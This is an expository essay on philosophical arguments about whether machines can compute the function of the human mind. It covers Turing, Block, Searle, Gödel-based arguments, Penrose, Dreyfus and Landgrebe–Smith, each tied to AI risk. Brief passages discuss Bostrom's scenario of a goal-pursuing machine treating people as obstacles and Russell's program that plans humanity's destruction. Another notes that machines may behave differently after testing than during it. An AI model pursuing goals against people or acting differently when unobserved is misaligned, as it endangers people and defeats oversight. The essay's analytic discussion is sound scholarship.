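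A machine that computed roughly the same function as a person's mind would write similar emails, find similar flaws in software and make similar plans. It would pose the same practical problem as a person with those abilities, whatever went on inside it. A rough match is enough because no two people have exactly the same *f*.

Describing the mind as a function *f* from inputs to outputs proves little by itself, because anything that responds to its surroundings has such a function, including a doorbell. The existence of *f* does not show that a computer could compute it, or that anyone could train a machine to do so. The description only rebuts the claim that a machine whose outputs matched ours would be harmless because it produced them in the wrong way.

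### Turing's game and Marr's levels

The idea of judging a machine by its responses goes back to Turing (1950). *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and give written answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version now known as the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

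Turing expected the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He considered this a strong objection, but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the imitation game well. He also said there was a mystery about consciousness, but that nobody had to solve it before answering whether a machine could play the game well.

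Later enthusiasts went further and treated passing the Turing test as thinking itself. *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers* (Schulman 2009) argues that this misreads Turing. Schulman reads the test as an admission that nobody can be certain whether another being thinks, so we have to rely on outward signs. Someone who wants to know whether a machine is dangerous can accept this reading, because the outward signs include everything the machine could do to people.

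A short conversation, though, is too easy a test of human-level AI. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025, judges spent five minutes chatting with a person and with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to play a character. They took the model for the human 73% of the time. Few people would conclude from this that GPT-4.5 could do most people's jobs. Matching the mind's inputs and outputs means matching all of a person's responses, including those that take months of work, and a five-minute chat samples very few of them.

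David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information: what it computes, what procedure it uses, and what physical medium it runs on. These help specify what the framing includes and leaves out. Schulman's example of alphabetizing a shelf of books shows how the levels differ.

At the first level, the task is to turn an unsorted shelf of books into an alphabetized one. At the second, there are several ways to do it. One is to find the alphabetically first book, put it at the left end, then look through the rest for the next. Another is to pick any book, move those that come before it to its left and those that come after it to its right, and sort each group the same way. At the third level, the sorter may be a librarian or a computer chip.

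Both procedures give the same result, but with 1,000 books the first takes 499,500 comparisons and the second takes about 11,000 on average. The input-output framing belongs to Marr's first level, but a machine's procedure and physical medium still affect how dangerous it is, because they affect how fast it runs and how much it costs.

Schulman adds that people can rarely describe a program's behaviour fully from the outside unless its designer has supplied the specification. Nobody has a specification for the human mind, but that does not rule out training an AI to match its behaviour. The same applies to Deutsch's similar point about creativity.

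### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that behaviour is not enough for intelligence, because the kind of information processing that produces it also matters. He described a machine that can hold a sensible conversation without working anything out, and he thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster. Its programmers first list every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When a judge types an opening line, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with that line and prints the next one. After each reply, it finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far and again prints the next line.

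The same method could in principle run a whole body. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar imagines replacing someone's brain with a computer that searches spreadsheets. Each row lists a possible state of the senses, the signals to send to the muscles in response, and the number of the sheet to open next. With only one sheet, the body would always respond to the same input in the same way and could never learn. Moving from sheet to sheet lets it behave as though it remembered and learned. If the sheets were correct, the body would do everything it would have done with its original brain.

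The difficulty is the size of the table. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical model might have 50,000 different ones. A conversation of 1,000 tokens is only a few minutes long. With 50,000 possibilities for each token, the number of possible conversations is:

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A lookup table of every possible conversation, with one atom per entry, would use them all once the conversations were about 17 tokens long, or about a sentence.

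Most of those conversations would be gibberish, but leaving them out would make little difference to Block's programmers. If only two continuations made sense at each point, there would still be about 10³⁰¹ conversations of 1,000 tokens. Pelczar thinks the spreadsheet machine would have a mind, but agrees that nobody could build such a machine.

If Block is right about the toaster, good answers do not prove intelligence, because a machine could give them without any. But a real machine that gives good answers to whatever people ask cannot be looking them all up. A small network can memorise much of the addition table for a 113-hour clock, but no machine can store a reply to every possible conversation. A language model with a trillion weights fits on a single large disk drive, so it can store many passages of text but not all those replies. It must compute most of its replies by a procedure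 that works for many inputs.

If a machine reliably does well on new questions, this rules out the objection that it only repeats stored answers. It does not show that the machine's procedure is good or that it is like a person's.

Hanoch Ben-Yami does not accept Block's argument. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, he agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but thinks we can tell this from how it uses language rather than from its inner process. He compares it to a man reciting love poetry that someone is whispering to him. The man's words are evidence about the whisperer, just as the machine's words are evidence about the programmers who wrote its answers in advance.

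The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially. Block's machine, a lookup table, doesn't avoid them, so by this standard it lacks intelligence. Pelczar replies that inefficiency is no reason to deny that something thinks, since human brains are probably less efficient than they could be and nobody concludes that people are mindless. He may be right about minds, but whether a machine is a practical threat still depends on its efficiency. Block's machine is not a threat, because it would need more atoms than the universe contains.

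If somebody could build Block's table, however, it would be as dangerous as the person it imitated, because it would behave the same way. His example only casts doubt on inferring a mind from behaviour.

### The Chinese room

John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, attacked what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind. He imagined himself in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he cannot read. He follows the rules to match shapes with other shapes, copies out the results and passes them back. The people outside think they are dealing with a Chinese speaker, but he does not understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer running the program does not understand Chinese either, because it does only what he does in the room.

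The general principle behind the story is that a program manipulates symbols according to their form, and that this can never be enough to give them meaning. Critics have attacked it in several ways. Causey, in *A Critique of Pure Computation*, defends Searle against four replies, including these three:

- Systems reply: the man is only one part of the room, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not understand Chinese. Critics such as the philosopher Jack Copeland respond that some part of the man might understand even if he did not.
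- Robot reply: symbols get their meaning from links with the world, so the program should control a robot with cameras and arms. Searle answered that the cameras would only give the man more symbols. Causey adds that the reply concedes something to Searle, because it asks for more than computation.
- Brain-simulator reply: suppose that the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Anyone who denied that it understood would seem to have to say the same of the speaker. Searle answered that simulating a thing does not duplicate it.

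Schulman separates three claims in Searle's Chinese room argument that people usually treat as one. The first is that a machine does not understand mathematics just because it follows the same formal steps as a person, which is plausible for a pocket calculator. The second is that a program could seem to understand without doing so. The third is that no program could ever produce understanding. Schulman thinks the third does not follow, because even if one program only seems to understand, others might really understand. He also thinks both sides tend to assume their conclusions. Defenders of the systems reply insist that the room understands, and Searle insists that it obviously does not.

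We can ask about danger without settling any of this, because Searle assumes in his thought experiment that the room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. The thought experiment therefore cannot be evidence that a machine's answers would be worse.

The room in the story seems harmless mostly because a man with a pencil is slow. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token. A person doing one per second without a break would need more than 6,000 years to produce a token, which a computer can produce in a fraction of a second. If someone asked the computer how to break into a power company's network, the answers would pose the same threat to the company whether or not anything in the computer understood them.

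### Machines without desires

Searle thought that his argument did bear on the danger from AI. In 2014 he reviewed *Superintelligence* in the *New York Review of Books*. In that book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that a machine much more intelligent than people might pursue its goals at our expense. Searle replied that computers have no intelligence, beliefs or desires of their own, and that people treat what happens in the circuits as calculation or as a game of chess, just as they treat pieces of paper as money. He accepted that this makes no difference for many purposes, since nobody minds whether the computer that flies an aeroplane is conscious. But he thought it matters if the fear is of a machine with malicious motives, because those motives would have to be real, and a machine without consciousness could not have real motives.

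Bostrom was worried about machines that choose actions because those actions lead to some result, and that treat people as obstacles or raw material on the way. Searle is right that people should not fear a computer's hatred if computers cannot hate, but Bostrom's argument did not rely on hatred. A chess program does not want to win in the sense that a person does, but it still takes its opponent's queen when that leads to a win, so its lack of desires does not protect the opponent.

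The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the point with another example in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He imagines someone analysing a program and finding that, when run, it will form and carry out a plan that destroys the human race. Learning whether the program will be conscious would give them no reason to change that prediction, so Russell concludes that competence is what matters.

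A machine's effects do not depend on how anyone interprets it, although computation itself, like money, may well exist only because people interpret things in a certain way. If a program opens the wrong valve in a chemical plant, gas escapes whether or not anyone thinks the program has beliefs.

A defender of Searle could argue instead that a machine without real desires would never stick to a plan. It might act only when asked, or lose track of its aim after a few steps. If true, this would be a good reason for calm. But this claim about how machines behave does not follow from the Chinese room, and people can test it by giving machines long tasks and watching what happens.

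Focusing on inputs and outputs can hide the limits of testing. Pelczar distinguishes what someone does from what they are disposed to do. An atheist pretending to be religious to escape persecution may behave just like a believer for years, but would behave differently in a more tolerant country. Likewise, two machines might respond identically in every test and differently afterwards. A machine's inner workings are therefore important evidence of what it will do next, even for someone who cares only about behaviour.

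### The loop between mind and world

Another objection is that it is already a mistake to divide the mind into inputs and outputs. People act while they are still taking in and processing input. They move their eyes to see better, pick things up to find out how heavy they are, and talk to discover what they think. Defenders of embodied cognition say that thinking takes place in this loop between brain, body and surroundings.

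To catch a ball, for example, a fielder could in principle estimate its speed and angle, calculate where it will land, and run there. An easier method is to run so that the ball keeps rising in view at a steady rate. A fielder who manages this will arrive where the ball comes down without calculating its path, because the running and the ball's flight replace much of the computation.

The framing can accommodate this loop. At each moment, the fielder's next step depends on what the fielder has seen and felt so far, so it is still an output of *f*. Each step changes what the fielder sees, which becomes part of the history for the next step. Turing's original definition of computation leaves out this exchange, since his machine gets all its input at the start. But Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that operating systems and AI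 models take in new inputs while they are running. They see such exchanges as more of a problem for the textbook definition of an algorithm than for actual software.

The brain has no clean line between input and processing, because the neurons that receive signals from the senses also receive signals from deeper inside. Pelczar compares their activity to the dent a thumb makes in dough, which depends on both the push and the resistance. He argues that the two contributions can still be distinguished, like two forces on a moving object. For practical purposes, people can draw the line wherever is convenient. For example, an employee who works from home deals with the company through a screen, a keyboard and a microphone. To replace that employee, a machine would only have to match what passes through them.

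The loop does make "roughly the same function" harder to achieve. When a machine acts in the world, a mistake can put it in a situation where it does worse, whereas a mistake on one of several separate questions doesn't affect the next answer. A machine that chooses correctly 99% of the time gets through 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. But feedback can also help the machine correct mistakes, as when a driver who drifts out of lane sees the white line and steers back. Whether errors build up or get corrected depends on the machine and the task, so good results on exam questions are weak evidence that a machine could manage a long project.

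Several further claims travel under the name of embodiment, and they have different consequences:

- Computability: Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that no computer can reproduce the chaotic coupling of brain, body and environment. If human performance depends on the coupling, their argument would limit what machines can do.
- Skill: the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that much human know-how comes from having a body and that nobody can reduce it to rules. This would limit machines that follow hand-written rules and machines that learn without anything like a body. It gives less reassurance about a robot, or about tasks that people do entirely through a screen.
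- Life: some philosophers, who call themselves enactivists, hold that a mind can exist only in a living thing that produces and maintains its own parts. A machine that does not maintain itself would then have no mind, but nothing follows about how well it could write software.

### Performance and consciousness

The same mixture appears in the wider debate about conscious machines. Campero and colleagues examine 14 objections to consciousness in digital computers and sort them by Marr's levels and by the strength of their claims. The mildest deny that computation is what makes something conscious but leave open whether a digital machine could be conscious anyway. Others raise practical difficulties, and the strongest rule out digital consciousness altogether. These objections concern consciousness, not danger, but one can also ask what each would mean for performance.

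| Objection | Marr's level | Would a machine have to perform worse? |
|---|---|---|
| The mind does something that no Turing machine can do | What is computed | Yes, if human performance depends on it |
| The mind's computation would take impossibly long on digital hardware | What is computed | Yes, unless a cheaper method gives results about as good |
| Consciousness needs analogue processing | Procedure | Only if digital approximations give worse results |
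| Consciousness depends on physical timing | Procedure | Only if the machine is too slow for the task |
| Consciousness depends on how a system's parts physically affect one another | Physical medium | No |
| Consciousness depends on the brain's electromagnetic fields | Physical medium | Only if the fields do useful work that nothing else can do |
| Consciousness needs a living body | Physical medium | Only if life gives abilities that a machine cannot get in another way |

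An objection can rule out conscious computers entirely without limiting what computers can do. Integrated information theory is the clearest case. Its supporters hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system physically affect one another, which they measure with a quantity called Φ (phi). Campero and colleagues reproduce an example of three tiny networks that all count eight input signals and then send one output signal. Because their internal connections differ, one has a high Φ, another has a lower Φ, and the third as a whole has none. The theory also gives a Φ of zero to any network in which signals travel only forwards, although such networks can carry out any input-output function. Someone who accepts the theory may be sure that no ordinary computer will ever be conscious, but must also grant that an unconscious system could do whatever a conscious one does.

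The analogue objection is harder to classify, because it may concern what digital computers can do or only whether they can be conscious. Brains use continuously varying quantities, such as the exact moment a neuron fires. A digital computer can only approximate these, and mathematicians have found some equations that an analogue device could solve but no digital computer can. Campero and colleagues say it is not yet known whether brains compute anything like this. If they do not, a good enough digital approximation should perform as well as a brain, and the objection would concern only consciousness.

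Pelczar similarly orders the main theories of mind by how much a machine would need to have a mind. Behaviourists require only the right dispositions to behave. Input-output functionalists also require something like a brain that produces those dispositions, but say its internal wiring doesn't matter. Mainstream functionalists, who are the majority, say the wiring matters too. The strictest theorists require living tissue.

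He illustrates the two extremes with a public disagreement from June 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, on the grounds that he knew a person when he talked to one. Block replied on Twitter that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information electrochemically, and that it would be foolish to think this doesn't matter. The two men could have agreed about everything LaMDA would ever write and still disagreed about whether it was sentient.

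Pelczar defends the second position, that wiring does not matter. He argues partly from evolution. Apart from general factors such as energy use, a brain's wiring mattered to natural selection only through its effects on behaviour. But selection also favoured brains for their cognitive abilities, such as memory and planning. Pelczar concludes that these abilities are input-output properties of the brain. A mainstream functionalist can answer that thinking might be how brains produce useful behaviour, not the production of it. Pelczar admits that his argument does not rule this out, and relies on finding his opponents' reasons for it inadequate.

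Pelczar treats consciousness separately, with another thought experiment. In it, a workbook of spreadsheets replaces the part of someone's brain that handles vision and sends exactly the same signals to the rest of the brain. A switch alternates between the workbook and the natural tissue. The person behaves identically throughout and, on Pelczar's view, has the same beliefs throughout. If their visual experience came and went with the switch, they would fail to notice a dramatic change in it. Pelczar thinks this is impossible in a sane and sober person, so he concludes that the experience stays the same. The argument relies on the claim that beliefs do not depend on wiring, which mainstream functionalists reject. But both sides have to agree that flipping the switch would not change the person's behavior, because Pelczar stipulates this.

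Pelczar thinks conscious, intelligent machines may be closer than most experts suppose. His theory requires less of a machine's wiring, but it still requires a lot of its behaviour. To have a mind just like a person's, a machine would need the same dispositions across everything the senses can take in and the muscles can do, and a language model matches at most the part that involves text. Pelczar does not think we can yet judge whether existing language models have beliefs or desires.

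## Can the mind do anything that no computer can?

A machine can match a person's responses only if a computer can produce them. Several philosophers and a Nobel Prize-winning physicist have argued that no computer can produce some human responses. By Rapaport's standard, only a mathematical or logical argument could establish this. The best-known attempt starts from a theorem about arithmetic.

### The Gödel argument

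A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them, precise enough for a machine to check every step. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent formal system that can handle a moderate amount of arithmetic, there is some true statement about whole numbers that it cannot prove.

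Gödel gave every formula and proof in the system, here called F, its own number, much as a computer stores a page of text as one long string of digits. Whether a particular proof establishes a particular formula then becomes a question about two numbers, which can be answered by calculation within F. Gödel used this code to construct a formula that is true exactly when F contains no proof of it. This formula is now known as the Gödel sentence of F, or G(F).

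Suppose F contained a proof of G(F). Then F could also prove, by calculation, that this proof exists, which amounts to proving that G(F) is false. F would have proved both G(F) and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G(F), and G(F) is true.

An Oxford philosopher, J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, turned this theorem into an argument about the mind:

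1. Take any machine that someone proposes as a model of a person's mathematical ability. It starts from fixed assumptions and works by fixed rules, so the arithmetical truths it can produce are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, the machine cannot produce G(F).
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.

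An engineer could add G(F) to the machine's axioms, but the result is a new system with a new Gödel sentence. The engineer could also add a procedure that generates Gödel sentences endlessly. Lucas replied that a machine with that procedure is still a machine, so it still has a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce. He offered a method for refuting, in turn, each machine proposed as a model of the mind, and claimed only that the mind is better than the machine in one respect.

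### Knowing that a system is consistent

Step 3 has a gap. Gödel's reasoning shows that G(F) is true *if* F is consistent, and F can normally prove this conditional statement itself. In 1986 the computer scientist Natarajan Shankar used a program to check a full proof of Gödel's theorem. To conclude that G(F) is true, a person also has to know that F is consistent. But Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, so if a person's mind were F, the person could not prove it either.

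A person can feel sure that a formal system is consistent and be wrong. In 1893 the logician Gottlob Frege published the first volume of a system that he believed would derive arithmetic from the basic laws of logic. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that it contained a contradiction. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so Frege's system proves its own Gödel sentence, which makes that sentence false. Anyone who had applied the recipe to Frege's system in 1901 would have asserted this false sentence while believing that they had recognized a truth that a machine could not.

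The recipe therefore works only for someone who can tell consistent systems from inconsistent ones, and no algorithm can do that in every case. Lucas would be assuming what he set out to prove if he said that people can do it because they are not algorithms.

Turing had argued in a 1947 lecture that Gödel's theorem limits machines that never make mistakes, but does not determine how intelligent a machine could be if it were not supposed to be infallible. Mathematicians make mistakes too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Putnam objected to Lucas in conversation that we may be consistent but unable to establish it, or that we may be inconsistent machines.

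Lucas answered that people contradict themselves by mistake. When they notice a contradiction, they usually give up one of the two claims, whereas an inconsistent machine would go on producing both, along with any other statement, however false.

This reply confuses a program's operations with its assertions. A language model can add and multiply its weights without error and still print that seven times eight is 54. A developer could also make a program look for contradictions in what it has printed and withdraw one of the conflicting statements. Like a person, the program would contradict itself at times without asserting everything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people might never draw conclusions from a contradiction they hold, or might reason in a "paraconsistent" logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement.

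Mathematicians can sometimes prove a system consistent by using assumptions that go beyond it. Gerhard Gentzen did this for elementary arithmetic in 1936, and Lucas cited his proof. But a doubter can ask whether the added assumptions are consistent. It is also unclear how anyone could prove their entire mind consistent this way, since the proof would need assumptions from outside that mind.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a different difficulty in 1967. Nobody can write down G(F) without understanding F thoroughly. If F is the system behind all human mathematics, it may be too complicated for any human to understand, so we could be machines that never find our own Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. They might help write the sentence down, but they would still have to establish that F was consistent.

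People have similar blind spots. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone else can see that it is. Nobody concludes from this that other people have a mental power that Lucas could not have.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) finds two separate arguments in the second book and thinks the neglected one is more interesting. It runs roughly as follows. Suppose that I am F, and that I know my reasoning leads only to truths. Then F proves only truths, and so does F′, which is F with the added axiom "I am F". So I can see that G(F′) is true. But F′ contains everything I can work out on the supposition that I am F, and it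 cannot prove G(F′). The contradiction seems to show that I am not F.

Chalmers blames the contradiction on the other assumption, that I know my own reasoning to be sound. He argues that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a machine. If so, the contradiction gives us reason to be modest about our own reliability rather than to think that we are not computers.

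Some critics of Penrose's argument also doubted that the mind is a machine. Feferman, a logician, found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but in *Penrose’s Gödelian argument* he pointed out technical errors in Penrose's logic. He said the argument did nothing to strengthen his opinion. Gödel was also inclined to believe that the mind surpasses any machine. In a lecture in December 1951, he claimed only that his theorems establish that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no human could ever solve. The philosopher Raatikainen counts both Gödel and Turing among the many who found the straightforward argument against mechanism flawed. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, agrees that the theorems alone do not refute mechanism.

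Even if the argument were sound, it would make little difference to the danger from AI. The machine would be unable to produce one particular kind of arithmetical sentence, but it would not need such sentences to write software, run a company or break into a bank.

### Penrose's quantum proposal

Penrose believed he had shown that human thought is uncomputable, so he looked for something in the brain that could make it so. He needed new physics, because ordinary quantum mechanics was not enough. A quantum computer can solve some problems much faster than an ordinary one, but given enough time, a Turing machine can compute every function that a quantum computer can.

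In quantum mechanics a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two states such as being here and being there. Measurements always find it in one place. Penrose proposed that gravity makes superpositions collapse by themselves, after a time of about

τ ≈ ħ / *E*

where ħ is a very small constant of nature and *E* is a measure of how much the two states differ in the way their mass is arranged. A superposition of two positions of a cat would collapse almost at once, while one involving a single electron could last for ages. Penrose also conjectured that no computer could work out the result of the collapse. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he suggested that the brain exploits such collapses in microtubules, protein tubes that help to give cells their shape.

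In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how long superpositions could survive in a brain. Water molecules and charged atoms constantly collide with everything there, and each collision helps to destroy a superposition, a process known as decoherence. He estimated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, and that a neuron could be in a superposition of firing and not firing for only about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. The brain's signals take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so by his estimates even the microtubule superposition would last only about a ten-billionth as long as the fastest signal.

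Hameroff and two colleagues disputed these assumptions in 2002. Using other values for the microtubules, they calculated 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds and suggested that orderly layers of water could extend this to as much as a tenth of a second. The two sides' estimates for the same structure differ by up to a factor of a trillion, and better measurements would do more to resolve the disagreement than further calculation.

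There is some experimental evidence that microtubules affect consciousness. In 2024, Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College reported that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about 69 seconds longer on average to pass out under an anaesthetic gas. This fits the idea that the gas acts partly on microtubules. But a drug can change how a cell works without any long-lived superposition, and the experiment did not detect one.

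For Penrose to be right, superpositions would have to last long enough in the brain to influence thought, they would have to actually influence it, and their collapse would have to follow an uncomputable law. Evidence for the first two would be a major discovery in biology, but a quantum computer might still be able to do what the brain does. Nobody has evidence for the third, which Penrose believed mainly because of the Gödel argument.

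### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus objected to the way most researchers were then building AI, which was to write programs that applied explicit rules to symbols. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, he argued that people do not get through ordinary life by applying such rules, and that these programs would fail for that reason.

One of Hubert Dreyfus's arguments, made with his brother Stuart, was about how people learn skills such as driving. Beginners are taught to change gear at a certain speed, but experienced drivers go by the feel and sound of the engine, on a hill or with a heavy load, without consulting any rule. Experts asked for their rules tend to recall the ones they learned as beginners, so a program based on their answers would drive like a beginner.

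His other argument was about relevance. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its past results and its jockey. But the horse may be allergic to a plant growing by the track, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and sometimes such a fact decides the race. A programmer could tell the machine to ignore allergies except when they matter. The machine would then need another rule for deciding when they matter, and that rule would have exceptions too.

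Dreyfus was largely right about programs with hand-written rules. But a trained network has no such rules for choosing what is relevant. Most language models instead use a mechanism called attention. To process "it" in the sentence "The cup fell off the shelf and it broke", the network calculates a score for each earlier word, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes in information from each word in proportion to its weight. "Cup" might get 0.7 and "shelf" 0.1. Training sets the numbers that produce these scores, so programmers don't have to write rules about falling cups.

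The network does follow rules in another sense, because a computer multiplies and adds its numbers exactly as instructed. Dreyfus allowed for this, pointing out that planets move according to equations without solving them. He denied that skilled people apply rules about gears or horses, but he did not deny that physical laws govern their brains. His argument therefore does not rule out a computer that behaves skilfully by doing billions of small calculations, none of which is about gears or horses.

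By the 1992 edition, Dreyfus had turned to neural networks and had a new objection, that a network might learn from examples but generalise in the wrong way. He retold a story, possibly apocryphal, about a network trained to pick out photographs with tanks in them. It failed on new photographs because it had learned to recognise the weather, which differed between the training photographs with tanks and those without. He suspected that a network would not judge similarity as we do unless it had needs, emotions and a body like ours.

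This claim is about what a machine will learn from a given set of examples, so in Guerzhoy's scheme it is an argument about learnability. Networks do pick up misleading patterns, but how often depends on the data and the method. Researchers can measure the rate by testing networks on new cases.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

A more recent argument covers every kind of software, including trained networks. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, credit Dreyfus with the right conclusion but want to put it on a mathematical footing. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics. In slightly shortened form, they argue:

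- A1: An AGI needs an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
- A2: The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
- B1: To emulate a system's behaviour, we need a mathematical model that lets us predict it.
- B2: It is impossible to build such models for complex systems.
- B3: The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- C: So an AGI is impossible.

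They claim that no machine will ever have the general abilities of a person, or even those of a crow. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They kept the core argument in the second edition (2025).

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects first to the word "impossible". Landgrebe and Smith say they mainly use it in the mathematical sense, as in the proof that no algorithm solves the halting problem, which derives a contradiction from the assumption that one exists. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof for B2. They often write that complex systems are beyond "existing" or "known" mathematics, which would leave room for new mathematics. But they say that the advance would have to be greater than the invention of calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought it would never come. Rapaport answers that our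 hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

One of their own examples, the *n*-body problem, weakens the step from mathematical impossibility to engineering impossibility. The problem is to find a general formula for the movements of several objects that attract one another by gravity. Such a formula may be impossible to find, but a computer can calculate the movements in small steps. Engineers did this accurately enough to send a spacecraft past Pluto in 2015, after a journey of more than nine years.

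Rapaport also observes that they come close to making B2 true by definition, because they describe complex systems as those that nobody can model reliably enough for technology. If so, the difficulty is in B3, where they would have to show that the brain is complex in this sense, in the respects that matter for intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith do offer independent signs of complexity. One is that a system is "non-ergodic", which means roughly that averages do not tell us how a single case develops over time. A simple coin-tossing game has this property. Each round, heads multiplies a player's money by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average over all players rises by 5% a round, but a player who gets one head and one tail has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what they started with, so most players who go on long enough lose nearly everything. Yet a program of a few lines can simulate the game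 perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith's harder cases are systems in which the possible states themselves keep changing, as they do in a living thing. Such systems are hard to model, but again this does not prove that modelling them is impossible.

Rapaport's other main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith expect a perfection from machines that people do not achieve. They want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are not that reliable. They complain that a conversation program may miss a pun or fail to respond properly to a cry for help, but people do this too. Rapaport remarks that a machine that did not get puns might still rule the world. He also thinks any useful model has to leave things out. For example, a balloonist needs to know the temperature and pressure of the gas and would only be distracted by the position of every atom.

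The two authors replied in the same journal issue that they had never required a perfect emulation. They argue that mathematics can describe regularities, while intelligence consists in dealing with what is new. They say nobody can model even a foraging parrot that solves an unfamiliar problem at the first attempt, so nobody knows how to emulate it at any level of exactness. They regard language models as narrow AI because the models respond only to prompts related to their training material.

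Rapaport had asked what turbulence, one of their main examples, has to do with thinking. They replied that blood flows turbulently through the vessels that supply the neurons, and that electric currents spread through the brain in a similar way. That may be so, but people can do the same sum before and after running upstairs, when their blood flows quite differently, so the sum evidently does not depend on the exact pattern of the flow.

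The reply is fair on perfection, but it does not support A2 and B1, the weakest premises. Developers train a network on examples and test the result, without a mathematical model of the brain. In answer to another critic, the authors concede that engineers can work this way. They say that a machine needs a testing scheme, which need not be mathematical, and that nobody has a mathematical model of how tyres slow a car. If engineers can make good tyres by testing them, it is unclear why a network that passes enough tests would need a predictive model of the brain.

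Landgrebe and Smith also argue that conversations vary too much for anyone to collect a suitable sample to train on. Conversations do vary widely, but a network that learns a general procedure does not need an example of every one, just as the network in Nanda's experiment learned to add pairs of numbers it had never seen. Generalization to new situations is a matter of degree.

### Continuous, noisy and chaotic brains

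Much of this comes from a simpler worry that a digital computer must always lose something, since it can only approximate the brain's smoothly varying quantities.

A digital computer loses some accuracy when it approximates a continuous process, but a programmer can choose how much. Suppose a neuron's voltage is 10 millivolts above its resting level and falls toward that level at a rate proportional to the remaining difference. After a certain period, the difference is exactly 3.679 millivolts to three decimal places. A computer can approximate this by dividing the period into ten steps and subtracting a tenth of the remaining difference at each one, which gives 3.487. With 100 steps, subtracting a hundredth each time, it gets 3.660. With 1,000 steps, subtracting a thousandth each time, it gets 3.677. Each tenfold increase in the number of steps cuts the error to about a tenth.

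Beyond some point, more accuracy is useless because the brain is noisy. If a voltage varies over a range of 100 millivolts and random disturbances shift it by about one, other cells can distinguish only about 100 levels. A computer needs seven binary digits to record which level it is. Ordinary digital audio uses 16 per sample, enough for 65,536 levels.

Infinite precision could in theory give a brain powers beyond a Turing machine. In 1995 the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann showed that an idealised neural network could have such powers if its weights were real numbers with endless digits. Those digits could, for instance, list the answer to the halting problem for every program in turn. But the network would have to read them without error. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that even a tiny amount of noise, of the kinds found in realistic models, makes such a network weaker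 than a Turing machine.

Randomness in the brain would not let the mind do anything a computer cannot, either. Claude Shannon and three colleagues proved in 1956 that a machine that tosses fair coins can reliably compute only what an ordinary Turing machine can. If a simulated brain needs unpredictable events, a random-number generator can supply them.

Chaos is a more serious problem for predicting a brain. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz encountered this in 1961, when he restarted a weather simulation from a printout and typed in 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The new run matched the old one at first, then diverged until the two no longer resembled each other.

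Measuring a chaotic system more accurately extends predictions only slightly. If an error doubles at every step, it takes about 30 steps to grow from one billionth to one. Making the measurement a thousand times more accurate adds only ten steps. Landgrebe and Smith make the same point about complex systems in general, writing that even an approximation will "deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport takes this as a claim about the time needed to compute a complete model, but it makes better sense as a claim about growing errors, which is correct for chaotic systems.

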